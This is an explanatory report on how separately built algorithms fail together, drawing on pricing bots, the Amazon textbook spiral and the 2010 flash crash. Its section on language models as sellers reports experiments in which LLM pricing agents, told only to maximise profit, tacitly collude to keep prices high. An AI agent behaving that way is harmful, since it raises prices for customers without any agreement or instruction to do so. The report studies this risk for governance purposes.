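# Flash crashes and runaway pricing bots as precedents for untested interactions between AI agents

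## How separately built algorithms can fail together

An interaction failure is harm that arises from how separately built algorithms respond to each other, even though each does what its maker built it to do. Suppose two rival companies each write a program to set the prices in their web shops. Each company tests its own program on old sales data and in trial runs, and finds nothing wrong. Then the programs go live and start to react to each other's prices. The result depends on both programs, and neither company could observe it beforehand because neither had the other's program to run. In 2011, two such programs, belonging to booksellers on Amazon, pushed a textbook's price into the millions of dollars. A far larger number of trading programs took part in the crash of US share prices on 6 May 2010.

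In 2006, before both events, Mogul warned in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* that complex systems often behave in ways that are hard to predict from their components, and that software would do so more as it grew more interconnected. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) raised a similar concern about AI in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observing that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". They were writing about agents inside one organisation, which can at least test all of them together.

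There is some experimental support. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), language models took turns in a joint deliberation, and changing only their order was enough to alter the group's output dramatically. Early judgments also spread through the group whether or not they were correct. This doesn't establish how often combinations go wrong, but most don't. Shops with automatic pricing, for example, operate side by side every day without incident. The harmful combinations differ from the rest largely because of feedback.

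### Feedback loops and loop gain

In a feedback loop, an algorithm's output changes the input that it or another algorithm reads next. For example, two radios from different makers stand in adjoining rooms. Each has a microphone and turns its volume up when the room gets noisier, which is sensible in a kitchen. A lorry parks outside the first room with its engine running and adds 10 units of noise. The first radio adds 0.8 units of volume for each unit of noise, so it plays 8 units louder. That sound carries through the open door to the second radio, which adds 0.9 units for each unit of noise and so plays 7.2 units louder. The first radio's microphone picks up the increase, and the first radio gets louder again.

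Loop gain is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance. Here it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the additions shrink from 7.2 units to 5.2 to 3.7, and the noise settles. In general, *k* trips turn a disturbance *d* into *d* × *g*^*k*, where *g* is the loop gain. If the cause persists, as the lorry does, the rounds add up to *d*/(1 − *g*) as long as *g* is below 1. Even a stable loop can therefore make a noise much louder. At a gain of 0.72, 10 units of engine noise end up as about 36, and at 0.95 they would end up as 200.

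If the second radio is replaced with a model whose factor is 1.5, the loop gain is 1.2. Each round is then a fifth bigger than the last, and both radios get louder until they reach their maximum volume. The first radio hasn't changed, and its maker could test it alone for years without finding the fault, because the gain depends on both radios. The gain also depends on the surroundings. If the door is pushed nearly shut, so that only half of the sound passes each way, the same two radios have a loop gain of 0.3 and their volumes stay stable.

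Real loops are seldom this simple. Some counteract a disturbance, as a thermostat does, but cause trouble when their corrections arrive late and overshoot. The factors can also change as systems adapt to one another, so a loop's gain next month may differ from the gain that was measured. Hammond and colleagues count such systems among the sources of dangerous feedback.

### Why nobody can test every combination

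Among *n* programs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because pairing each program with the *n* − 1 others counts every pair twice. Ten programs make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500. If each of a hundred programs has five versions, every pair has 25 version combinations. Testing them all under twenty different market conditions takes 4,950 × 25 × 20 = 2,475,000 tests for the pairs alone. At a minute per test, that is 4.7 years on one computer, though less than two days on a thousand.

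Testing every pair of programs takes a lot of work but is not hopeless. It does not cover larger groups, however, which can fail even when every pair is safe. For example, if three radios in one open room each have a factor of 0.6, any two of them on their own have a loop gain of 0.36 and pass. With all three switched on, each microphone picks up two neighbours. If all three get one unit louder, each microphone picks up two extra units and its radio responds with 1.2 more, so the noise grows. The number of possible groups of two or more among *n* programs is 2^*n* − *n* − 1, which is 1,013 for ten programs, more than a million for twenty, and about 1.3 × 10^30 for a hundred.

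Testing AI systems takes even more work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that a group of agents can start twice from exactly the same state and reach different outcomes, so testers have to repeat every run to get usable statistics.

Nobody can draw a good sample of groups to test across company boundaries, because nobody holds all the programs. Such a sample would otherwise catch the common problems without testing every group, since most programs never meet. Reid and colleagues argue that no single participant can evaluate the combined system, because it contains other firms' agents, which the participant can neither inspect nor move into its own test environment. Their fallback is to test against stand-ins, such as more copies of one's own agent, but they concede that the result then depends heavily on one's assumptions about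 how other people build theirs. The radio example shows how such a test can mislead. The first maker, testing two of its own sets together, would measure a loop gain of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and ship the product.

### How shares trade

Some of the best-recorded possible cases of interaction failure come from stock exchanges, and describing them requires a few terms. An order book is an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell a share, ranked by price. A limit order is an order to trade at a stated price or better, and it can wait in the book until somebody accepts it. A market order trades at once at the best price available. *Understanding Order Types*, an investor bulletin from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US share-trading regulator, gives the example of a buyer who orders 1,000 shares when the market price is $3.00. The buyer may get 500 at that price and pay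 more for the other 500 because no more are on offer at $3.00. Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much.

A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. At that level it becomes a market order, so the level is a trigger and guarantees nothing about the price the seller gets. Here is an invented order book, showing only the buyers:

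| Price offered | Shares wanted |
|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 |
| $9.90 | 300 |
| $9.70 | 400 |
| $9.20 | 500 |
| $8.00 | 500 |

A trader sells 600 shares with a market order. The sale uses up the two highest bids, and the last trade takes place at $9.90. That triggers one investor's stop-loss order at $9.90, and 400 shares sell at $9.70. The new price triggers another investor's stop-loss order at $9.75, and 500 shares sell at $9.20. The highest remaining bid is $8.00. Without the stop-loss orders, the price would have stopped falling at $9.90.

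Every order worked as designed. Selling lowered the price, the lower price triggered more selling, and the strength of this loop depended on how many shares buyers were waiting to buy. If they had wanted 5,000 shares at $10.00, neither stop-loss order would have fired. An investor can guard against a terrible price with a stop-limit order, which will not execute below a set price but may not sell at all. Some brokers and trading venues trigger stop-loss orders on the last sale price and others on quoted prices, as the SEC notes, so two orders set at the same level can fire at different times.

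A high-frequency trader is a firm whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. Many of these firms post offers to buy and to sell at the same time and profit from the small difference between the two prices. They can withdraw those offers as fast as they placed them, so liquidity that looks ample may suddenly disappear.

A US share also has no single order book. In *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), the SEC counted 17 exchanges in operation, up from eight plus Nasdaq in 2005. It also counted 33 alternative trading systems, which match buyers and sellers without being registered as exchanges. The Texas Bankers Association reported in *Texas Stock Exchange celebrates official launch of trading* (2026) that another exchange, in Texas, has since finished its phased opening. Trading away from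 the exchanges made up 50.1% of US share volume in July 2026, according to *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), a briefing from the exchange operator Cboe.

According to the SEC, hidden orders also accounted for 30.7% of stock volume at the median exchange in the second quarter of 2025, up from 16.0% ten years earlier. The brokers that handle most of the money connect to all or nearly all the exchanges, and their routing programs send orders from one to another in search of the best price. Trouble on one exchange can therefore spread to others, and a firm that tests its program on a single exchange covers only a small part of the market.

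### AI agents and agent ecosystems

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that acts through tools with little human direction. Reid and colleagues describe it as repeating a cycle of planning the next step, acting and observing the outcome. A language model does the planning. The software around it turns the model's output into actions, such as sending a message or running code, and feeds the results back in. Because an agent acts on what it observes, and its actions can change what other agents observe, it can become part of a feedback loop. Testing is different for an agent than for a simple pricing program because an agent has no one-line rule from which its owner can read off how strongly it responds to a rival's price.

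Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) includes agents that interact only by changing a shared environment in its definition of a multi-agent system. Trading programs mostly interact this way, through prices and orders that don't reveal whose program is on the other side.

An agent ecosystem consists of many AI agents from different developers and owners that act in the same markets, platforms or networks. In mid-2026 commercial ecosystems of this kind were still limited. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that companies rarely set out to connect agents with one another. They ran assistants for their own staff, or customer-facing agents with narrow tasks and strict limits. Connections were starting to form in dealings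 with customers and suppliers. Customers' own agents had begun to use company services, and agents from the vendor Pactum were negotiating with Walmart's suppliers, though humans still negotiated for the suppliers.

How much anyone can do about a failure depends on who governs the agents. One organisation may control all of them. Several organisations may have agreed to common rules, as sellers in an online marketplace and trading firms on a stock exchange do. Or the agents may meet on the open internet, with nobody in charge.

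### Four tests of a good precedent

Plenty of automated systems have gone wrong in ways that say little about agents from different developers. A past case makes a good precedent if it passes four tests:

1. Different makers built the algorithms independently.
2. Each algorithm worked as its maker had designed it.
3. The harm came from the interaction between the algorithms.
4. No single builder could have found the problem by testing its own algorithm alone.

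Independence matters because a firm that owns every part can inspect and change every part. The requirement that each algorithm worked as designed excludes ordinary bugs, which ordinary testing can catch, but it is hard to apply. A program with no ceiling on its output may work to its specification, and a critic can still call the missing limit a design fault. It seems fairest to go by what the maker set out to build and to note the missing limit separately.

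To decide whether the harm came from the interaction, an investigator asks what would have happened without one of the algorithms. That question is easy to answer for two radios, but answering it for a market with thousands of programs takes good records and a fair amount of inference, and experts can disagree.

Hindsight distorts judgements about testing, because after an accident everybody knows which partner was dangerous and can simulate it, whereas the builder would have had to guess. A builder may still be able to prevent a problem it cannot find. For example, the radio maker can cap the volume even though it cannot learn its neighbours' factors.

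Few real cases clearly pass all four tests, but those that pass only some can still be useful. For example, a crash that began with one firm's faulty software may show how the damage spread through other firms' sound software. The following sections apply the tests to pricing programs, the crash of 6 May 2010 and later market crashes.

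## Pricing bots: runaway spirals and prices that settle too high

In April 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went on Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper of which was $1,730,045.91.

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) traces the book's rising price to the rules two sellers used. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen at first suspected a joke, but both sellers were large and well reviewed, and both prices had gone up the next day. He worked out the rules by watching the prices for a while.

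The two rules are enough to rebuild the prices. In this table only profnath's opening price comes from Amazon's page, and the rest is multiplication:

| Step | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| profnath updates | $2,194,440 | $2,198,177 |
| bordeebook updates | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| profnath updates | $2,783,492 | $2,788,232 |
| bordeebook updates | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

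At the end of the second day Eisen saw bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57, less than two dollars from the calculated price.

The loop gain is 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684, so prices rose by 27% a day and doubled about every 2.9 days. Ten rounds multiply a price by 10.78, which takes $2,198,177 to about $23,698,690. The actual peak, on 18 April, was $23,698,655.93. The dates also fit ten daily rounds. According to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which relayed a CNN report, Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April.

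Nobody recorded how the spiral began, but the two programs may have been raising their prices for weeks before anyone noticed. If bordeebook's copy started at around $135, a plausible price for a scarce textbook, it would have taken about 41 days to reach the price the laboratory saw.

### What the product of the two factors decides

When two sellers each charge a fixed multiple of the other's price, each round of repricing multiplies the price by the product of the two multiples, called the loop gain. Prices grow exponentially if the loop gain is above 1, as they did here, and fall towards zero if it is below 1. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 1% have a loop gain of 0.9801, so a $100 item falls to $1 in about 230 rounds.

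If the two sellers' multipliers have a product of exactly 1, the price stays wherever the last disturbance left it. Suppose one seller prices 20% below the other, and the other prices 25% above the first, so that 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If a weekend sale cuts the price by 10%, the price stays 10% lower afterward because neither rule restores it. Over months, the price drifts as such disturbances accumulate.

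One seller alone could have ended the Amazon spiral early by setting a price ceiling. If bordeebook had capped its price at $200, a price starting at $135 would have reached the cap on the second day. Bordeebook's copy would then have stayed at $200 and profnath's at $199.66. The cap doesn't change the loop gain of 1.27, so the price would still climb to the cap, but somebody might buy the book at $200.

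Another fix is to tie the price partly to something outside the loop. Suppose bordeebook had averaged its usual figure with a fixed $150. Changes in profnath's price would then have had half their usual effect on bordeebook's, cutting the loop gain to 0.634. The fixed half contributes $75, so bordeebook's price would have settled at 75/(1 − 0.634), or about $205. The actual rules set each seller's price using only the other seller's price.

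### Why the sellers did it and who stopped it

Eisen could see the prices but had to infer the sellers' reasons for them. He presumed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Bordeebook's rule was harder to explain, because a seller that always charges more should get no orders. Eisen's preferred explanation was that bordeebook didn't own a copy. It had far more customer ratings than profnath, and it may have counted on some buyers paying extra for a trusted seller. It would then have had to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, and the 27% markup would have left it a profit.

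On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon dropped to $134.97, which was 1.27059 times as much, the same ratio as before, so its program was evidently still running. Accounts differ on who stepped in. Eisen wrote only that somebody had noticed. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credited profnath, while Druett (2011) wrote as though Amazon had noticed. The order of the price changes suggests that profnath acted first, but it would have been the same if Amazon had alerted profnath.

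As a precedent, the case comes close to passing all four tests. Each program did what its seller set it up to do, although Eisen noted that neither had a sanity check on its prices. The spiral required both programs. Testing profnath's rule against a fixed list of prices would have shown it pricing the book slightly below the competition, as intended. It is unclear, though, whether different makers built the programs. The two sellers clearly chose different strategies, but companies were already selling pricing software to Amazon traders, and one vendor could have supplied both.

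The harm was slight because few people would pay millions for a textbook. When a price falls by mistake, the seller loses much more, because buyers rush to order.

### One penny on Amazon, December 2014

Between 7 and 8 p.m. on 12 December 2014, goods from many independent sellers on Amazon's British site went on sale for as little as one penny. All the sellers used RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts prices to keep them competitive. According to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), the video game retailer Go2Games shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59. Digital Trends' *Christmas comes early for UK Amazon shoppers* reported that another retailer had counted 1,600 orders by the end of the hour. Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders.

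The vendor's statements suggest a fault in its own software rather than an interaction between bots, although the episode resembles the book spiral in reverse and Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) described a "self-reinforcing loop" that repriced goods down to a penny. In emails to clients, the vendor called the trouble "an issue with our software". Its chief executive said in a statement printed by ChannelX (2014) that a problem with RepricerExpress had caused incorrect prices to go to Amazon. Two days later the company was still looking for the underlying cause, so some kind of loop inside the software remains possible. Even then, the loop would have belonged to one vendor, who could have tested all of it.

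So this was one company's fault, not an interaction failure. It hit many businesses at once because they had all rented the same program. A minimum price on each item would have limited the loss whatever the cause, and many commercial repricing tools let sellers set minimum and maximum prices.

### High prices without an agreement

A $23 million textbook or a penny phone is obviously mispriced, but pricing programs can also harm buyers with prices that look ordinary.

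Economists judge such prices against two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price while the others kept theirs. The monopoly price is what one owner of all the shops would charge. Economists call anything above the competitive price supracompetitive. For collusion in the strict sense, they also look for a pattern in which sellers keep prices up by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" to describe AI agents' pattern of behaviour and its effects, without any claim about intent.

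Here is an invented example of how punishment works. Two shops each earn $100 a day at a high price and would each earn $50 at the competitive one. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $150 a day until the rival reacts. If the rival's manager checks prices once a week, undercutting brings in an extra $350. Five days of price war then cost $250, so the shop still comes out $100 ahead. If the rival has a program that reacts the next day, undercutting brings in only an extra $50, and the same price war leaves the shop $200 behind. When both shops use programs this fast, neither gains by cutting its price, even though they have made no agreement.

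### Sellers that learn by trial and error

The standard demonstration comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They put two simulated sellers with similar products into a market and gave each a simple learning method called Q-learning. Each seller could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices of the previous round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and with 15 choices in each, a table of 3,375 entries. An entry estimates the long-run profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation. After every round the program updates one entry:

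new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation)

Here *α* sets how fast new experience replaces old, and *δ*, which was 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. At first the programs picked prices at random. Over time they did so less often and relied more on their tables. They had no instructions to cooperate, no way to exchange messages and no prior knowledge of the market.

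Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain on a scale from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for monopoly profits. The gain was between 70% and 90% across all the settings they tried. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. When one of two sellers had half the other's costs, the gain fell only from 85% to 76%.

High profits alone could mean that the programs had simply learned badly, so Calvano and colleagues tested whether they punished price cuts. Once prices had settled, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and in most cases prices returned to the old level after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory, and so could not punish cuts, most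 of the extra profit disappeared. The extra profit also shrank, to 16%, when *δ* was 0.35 and future profits hardly counted. Much of that 16% could come from rounding, because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive price. Together, these results are good evidence that the programs had learned a strategy.

Real sellers may never get that far. At a middling setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that German petrol stations change prices about once an hour, and at that rate 850,000 rounds would take 97 years. Calvano and colleagues left the time scale open, but noted that prices began to rise much earlier. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) adds that so much experimenting would cause a real firm heavy losses, and in many industries would bankrupt it or get its managers fired.

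A firm could avoid those losses by training its program in a simulation. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, reports that collusion broke down when researchers moved trained programs from the training environment to the market. This may be the strongest objection to expecting collusion between separately built algorithms. The simulated sellers had adapted to each other from the first round, whereas programs from two companies would start with strategies learned against other opponents. The review also describes work in which enough random experimentation removed the collusion, and it found little evidence that firms use Q-learning for pricing.

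Other learning methods give mixed results. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested more advanced algorithms in the same simulated market, and in some runs they learned to collude much faster. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market in which the cheaper seller takes all the customers. It paired seven conventional learning algorithms in every combination for ten million rounds. One of the seven, known as UCB, favours options whose payoff is still uncertain. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices, but two copies of UCB ended near the highest price allowed, at 0.93 on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the ceiling). Simulated learners can evidently reach high prices on their own, but whether they do depends heavily on the algorithm and the market.

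### Petrol stations in Germany and Sweden

Evidence from a real market avoids the problem of artificial learning times. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and the stations must report their prices to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these data to study what happened to margins, the part of the price left after a station pays for its fuel.

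The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four pricing behaviors: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017, when vendors were promoting the software.

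Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins. To address this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of the same brand had adopted, reasoning that headquarters may encourage or subsidise the purchase. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), by team members Clark and Ershov, puts the resulting rise in margins at roughly 15%. An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues put it at 9%.

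Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted a pricing bot, and then by almost 40% compared with markets with no adopters. Better demand forecasting should help a station whatever its neighbours do, so this pattern suggests that competition had weakened. Clark and Ershov also report that in markets where every station had adopted, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut at once, while its response to price rises did not change. That is consistent with punishing rivals for price cuts, though prompt price matching would look much the same.

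The German study cannot show which programs the stations were running. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from a single vendor, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations used the same program, or one that pooled their data, the case looks more like one company setting prices for several competitors than like separately built algorithms interacting. Clark and Ershov call for a census of pricing software because the two possibilities have different consequences for regulators.

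Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, knew which algorithm each Swedish station used and when, information that was missing in Germany. Only a handful of stations used AI between 2021 and 2023. Their margins were somewhat lower on average than without AI, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This is evidence against the claim that AI pricing always raises margins, but it doesn't contradict the German result, which appeared only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. That must be rare in Sweden, where so few stations had it. Most Swedish chains used simpler programs with fixed rules. In markets with two stations, algorithms of either kind reacted faster to price cuts than people did.

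*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also lists two field studies of online shops. Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with tacit collusion, meaning collusion without communication. Brown and MacKay found that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology, so higher prices don't seem to require identical software or learning on both sides.

### Language models as sellers

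A language model is already trained, so it does not need the 97 years of training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learning programs in Calvano's market with two agents built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. In each round, an agent received its unit cost, up to 100 rounds of price history, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. It then wrote new notes and set a price. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions contained nothing about cooperating, punishing or avoiding price wars, or about the competitor being a machine.

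Fish and colleagues ran this experiment 42 times, 21 with each of two versions of the instructions. Each run lasted 300 rounds, which would take twelve and a half days at one price change an hour. The first version told the agents not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the second reminded them that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions. With the first, they were markedly higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly maximum.

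The agents' notes suggest part of the reason. Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, nearly all of them about avoiding one. An agent's written reason may not be the real cause of its decision, so they also rewound the simulations to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence warning against price wars, and let it set the next price. The agents charged substantially more than they had with their original notes. Fish and colleagues got similar results with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

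In the main experiment both sellers used the same model and the same instructions, which makes coordination easier. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the two firms used different pricing agents, but *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that differences between agents undermine collusion, particularly differences in patience, because an agent that cares less about future profit has more to gain from cutting its price now. Most studies also have only two sellers, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out, and both theory and laboratory experiments indicate that collusion gets harder as firms are added.

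Bichler and colleagues found that the software around the model can matter as much as the model. In one set-up, the agent saw the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices high even in the market where the cheaper seller makes all the sales. In another set-up, the agent saw only a summary and, every 25 rounds, issued a new set of probabilities for charging different prices. Two such agents moved towards the competitive price. An authority that checked only the model and its instructions therefore could not tell which outcome to expect.

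Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent that posted single prices with one that issued probabilities every round and could not see its rival's prices. The first held its price high, and the second learned to sell just below it. Occasionally the first cut its price briefly to win some customers, then raised it again. Prices kept moving, but both sellers' prices stayed above cost. A developer who had tested either agent only against copies of itself would not have seen this pattern.

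AI agents can also cause harm by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to supply. The firms ended up dividing the market without exchanging messages, each specialising in different goods.

All of these experiments are simulations in which customers follow a formula. Real sellers face changing costs, stock limits, new competitors and shoppers who go elsewhere, and some will have a person approve each price. AI pricing is nonetheless spreading. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing, although nobody has yet measured the effect on competition there. The experiments are also relevant to markets where AI agents do both the buying and the selling.

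### Detecting a price that stays put

The price of the book on flies rose by 27% a day, and almost any alarm on sudden price moves would have caught it. The same alarm would miss most cases in which prices settle too high. In 64% of the sessions that Calvano and colleagues examined closely, both programs ended on constant prices, and in most of the others they alternated between two prices. When the experimenters disturbed those prices, the disturbance died out within a few rounds. The market was stable as measured by loop gain, but its prices were too high.

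Recognising that a steady price is too high requires an estimate of the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand that sellers rarely publish. The German study could do this because there was a public record of petrol prices from before and after the software arrived, and it could compare towns where every station had adopted it with towns where none had.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could also test a pricing program directly, by feeding it simulated price cuts and seeing whether it retaliates to keep prices high. The results would be hard to interpret, because ordinary competitors also lower their prices after a rival does. Sellers have little reason to volunteer for the test. Bordeebook and profnath lost any chance of a sale while their spiral lasted, but firms whose programs settle on a high price earn more, and according to Clark and Ershov, adopting such software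 would not by itself break competition law in most countries.

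## The flash crash of 6 May 2010, step by step

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within a few minutes and then recovered almost as fast, without any news to explain either move. Thousands of traders and their separately built programs took part, and they left much better records than the two booksellers on Amazon. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published their findings on 30 September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the main passages and adds an analysis of every trade in the market where the fall began.

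Traders in that market buy and sell the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' share prices. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because if prices fall, it gains on the contracts roughly what it loses on the shares. All E-minis trade in a single order book run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

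### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Traders were nervous before the crash began. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), investors were moving money into safer assets and paying more for insurance against a Greek default because of the European debt crisis. The main share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close, according to an extract on TraderPlanet from the final report, and buyers were becoming scarce.

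At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, identified by the press as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already owned. Its automated program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The magazine aiCIO explained that the 9% limit was meant to spread out the sale and keep it from pushing the price down. The reasoning is that the market can absorb larger sales when more contracts are being traded.

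For the first ten minutes or so, other traders absorbed the selling. High-frequency traders bought about 3,000 contracts, and long-term investors bought too. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis and sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that follows the same index and trades on stock exchanges. Their trades moved some of the selling from the futures market into the share market.

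High-frequency traders don't keep what they buy for long, and soon they were selling too. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) date the steep fall from about 2:42. The E-mini lost nearly 5% in the next three and a half minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, yet their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Many of the contracts passed from one high-frequency trader to another, which Kirilenko and colleagues compare to a game of hot potato.

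By 2:45:28, buyers' standing offers totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the total at the start of the day. At the pace of the previous 14 seconds, sellers would have used them up in about a quarter of a second if nobody had added more.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at CME stopped trading for five seconds. It acts when waiting stop-loss orders would move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points (about 0.6%) either way. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a single price for reopening. The E-mini had fallen to 1,056 points and began to rise almost at once. By 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the fall.

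The price recovered because buyers came back, even though the fund's program was still selling. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and according to the CFTC and SEC it finished at around 2:51. It therefore sold the other 40,000 in under six minutes while the price was rising, more than twice as fast as when it was falling.

CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) credits the five-second pause with bringing buyers back. The timing fits, and the pause gave slower traders a chance to see the low price and place bids. But Aldrich and colleagues found another change at nearly the same moment. Since the start of the crash, reports of SPY trades had been reaching the public record later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be marked as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have stayed away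 because they couldn't trust the prices on their screens, and returned once they could tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues could not determine whether the delays helped cause the crash or merely resulted from the rush of trading, and they acknowledge that the pause may have been needed to clear the delays.

### How trading volume fed back into the selling

The fund's program set its sales by trading volume, and its own sales were part of that volume. Anyone who bought from it and resold added to the volume as well. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let *S* be the number of contracts the program sells this minute, *B* the trading that has nothing to do with those sales, and *k* the number of times other traders resell each contract. This minute's volume is then *B* + (1 + *k*)*S*, and next minute the program sells

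0.09 × (*B* + (1 + *k*)*S*)

One extra contract sold this minute leads to 0.09(1 + *k*) extra contracts next minute, so that is the loop gain. If it is below 1, the selling settles at 0.09*B*/(1 − 0.09(1 + *k*)). With *B* at 10,000 contracts a minute, the results are:

| Resales per contract (*k*) | Loop gain | Steady selling per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 989 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1,233 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1,957 |
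| 8 | 0.81 | 4,737 |
| 11 | 1.08 | keeps growing |

If each contract is resold five times (*k* = 5), the program sells about twice as much as it would with no resales. If *k* is above about 10, the gain exceeds 1 and the program sells more every minute until it has nothing left to sell.

The day's records give a rough idea of the real loop gain. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues report that 498,542 contracts changed hands between 2:32 and the pause. Investors who were mainly selling that day sold 94,101 of them, or one in every 5.3. Even if those sales had caused all the other trading, *k* would average only about 4.3 and the loop gain 0.48. That is enough to raise the program's selling by about three quarters, but not to make it grow without limit. Contracts changed hands much faster in the last few seconds, but the program based its selling on volume over a whole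 minute, so it could hardly have responded before the pause.

The loop is also slow, since even at a gain of 1.08 the selling would take nine minutes to double. The loop probably helps explain why the sale went so quickly, but not why the price collapsed between 2:42 and 2:45. A loop through the price could work much faster, because a falling price can set off stop-loss orders and lead fast traders to cut their holdings within seconds.

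The speed of the sale still mattered. Over the previous three days, traders had exchanged an average of about 4,600 contracts a minute at that time of the afternoon. At 9% of that volume, selling 75,000 contracts would have taken about three hours, but the fund finished in about 19 minutes. The 9% rule rested on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. On 6 May, volume rose partly because fast traders were reselling the same contracts to one another, even as buyers were disappearing.

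### Shares that sold for a penny

Most shares fell roughly in line with the index. According to the CFTC and SEC, about 86% of US-listed securities had lows for the day within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price. The other 14% fell further, and some traded at one cent while the E-mini was already recovering.

By then many of the firms that normally post offers to buy and sell shares had withdrawn. According to extracts on Benzinga from the final report, many firms have automatic trading pauses triggered by various combinations of market signals. Pausing makes sense for a single firm, because a sudden fall of 5% may mean that its data are wrong, and if the fall is real, the firm can lose a great deal by continuing to buy. But the firms were watching many of the same prices, so a lot of them paused at about the same time. This is correlated behaviour, in which many agents take the same action at once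 because they share a model, data or a trigger.
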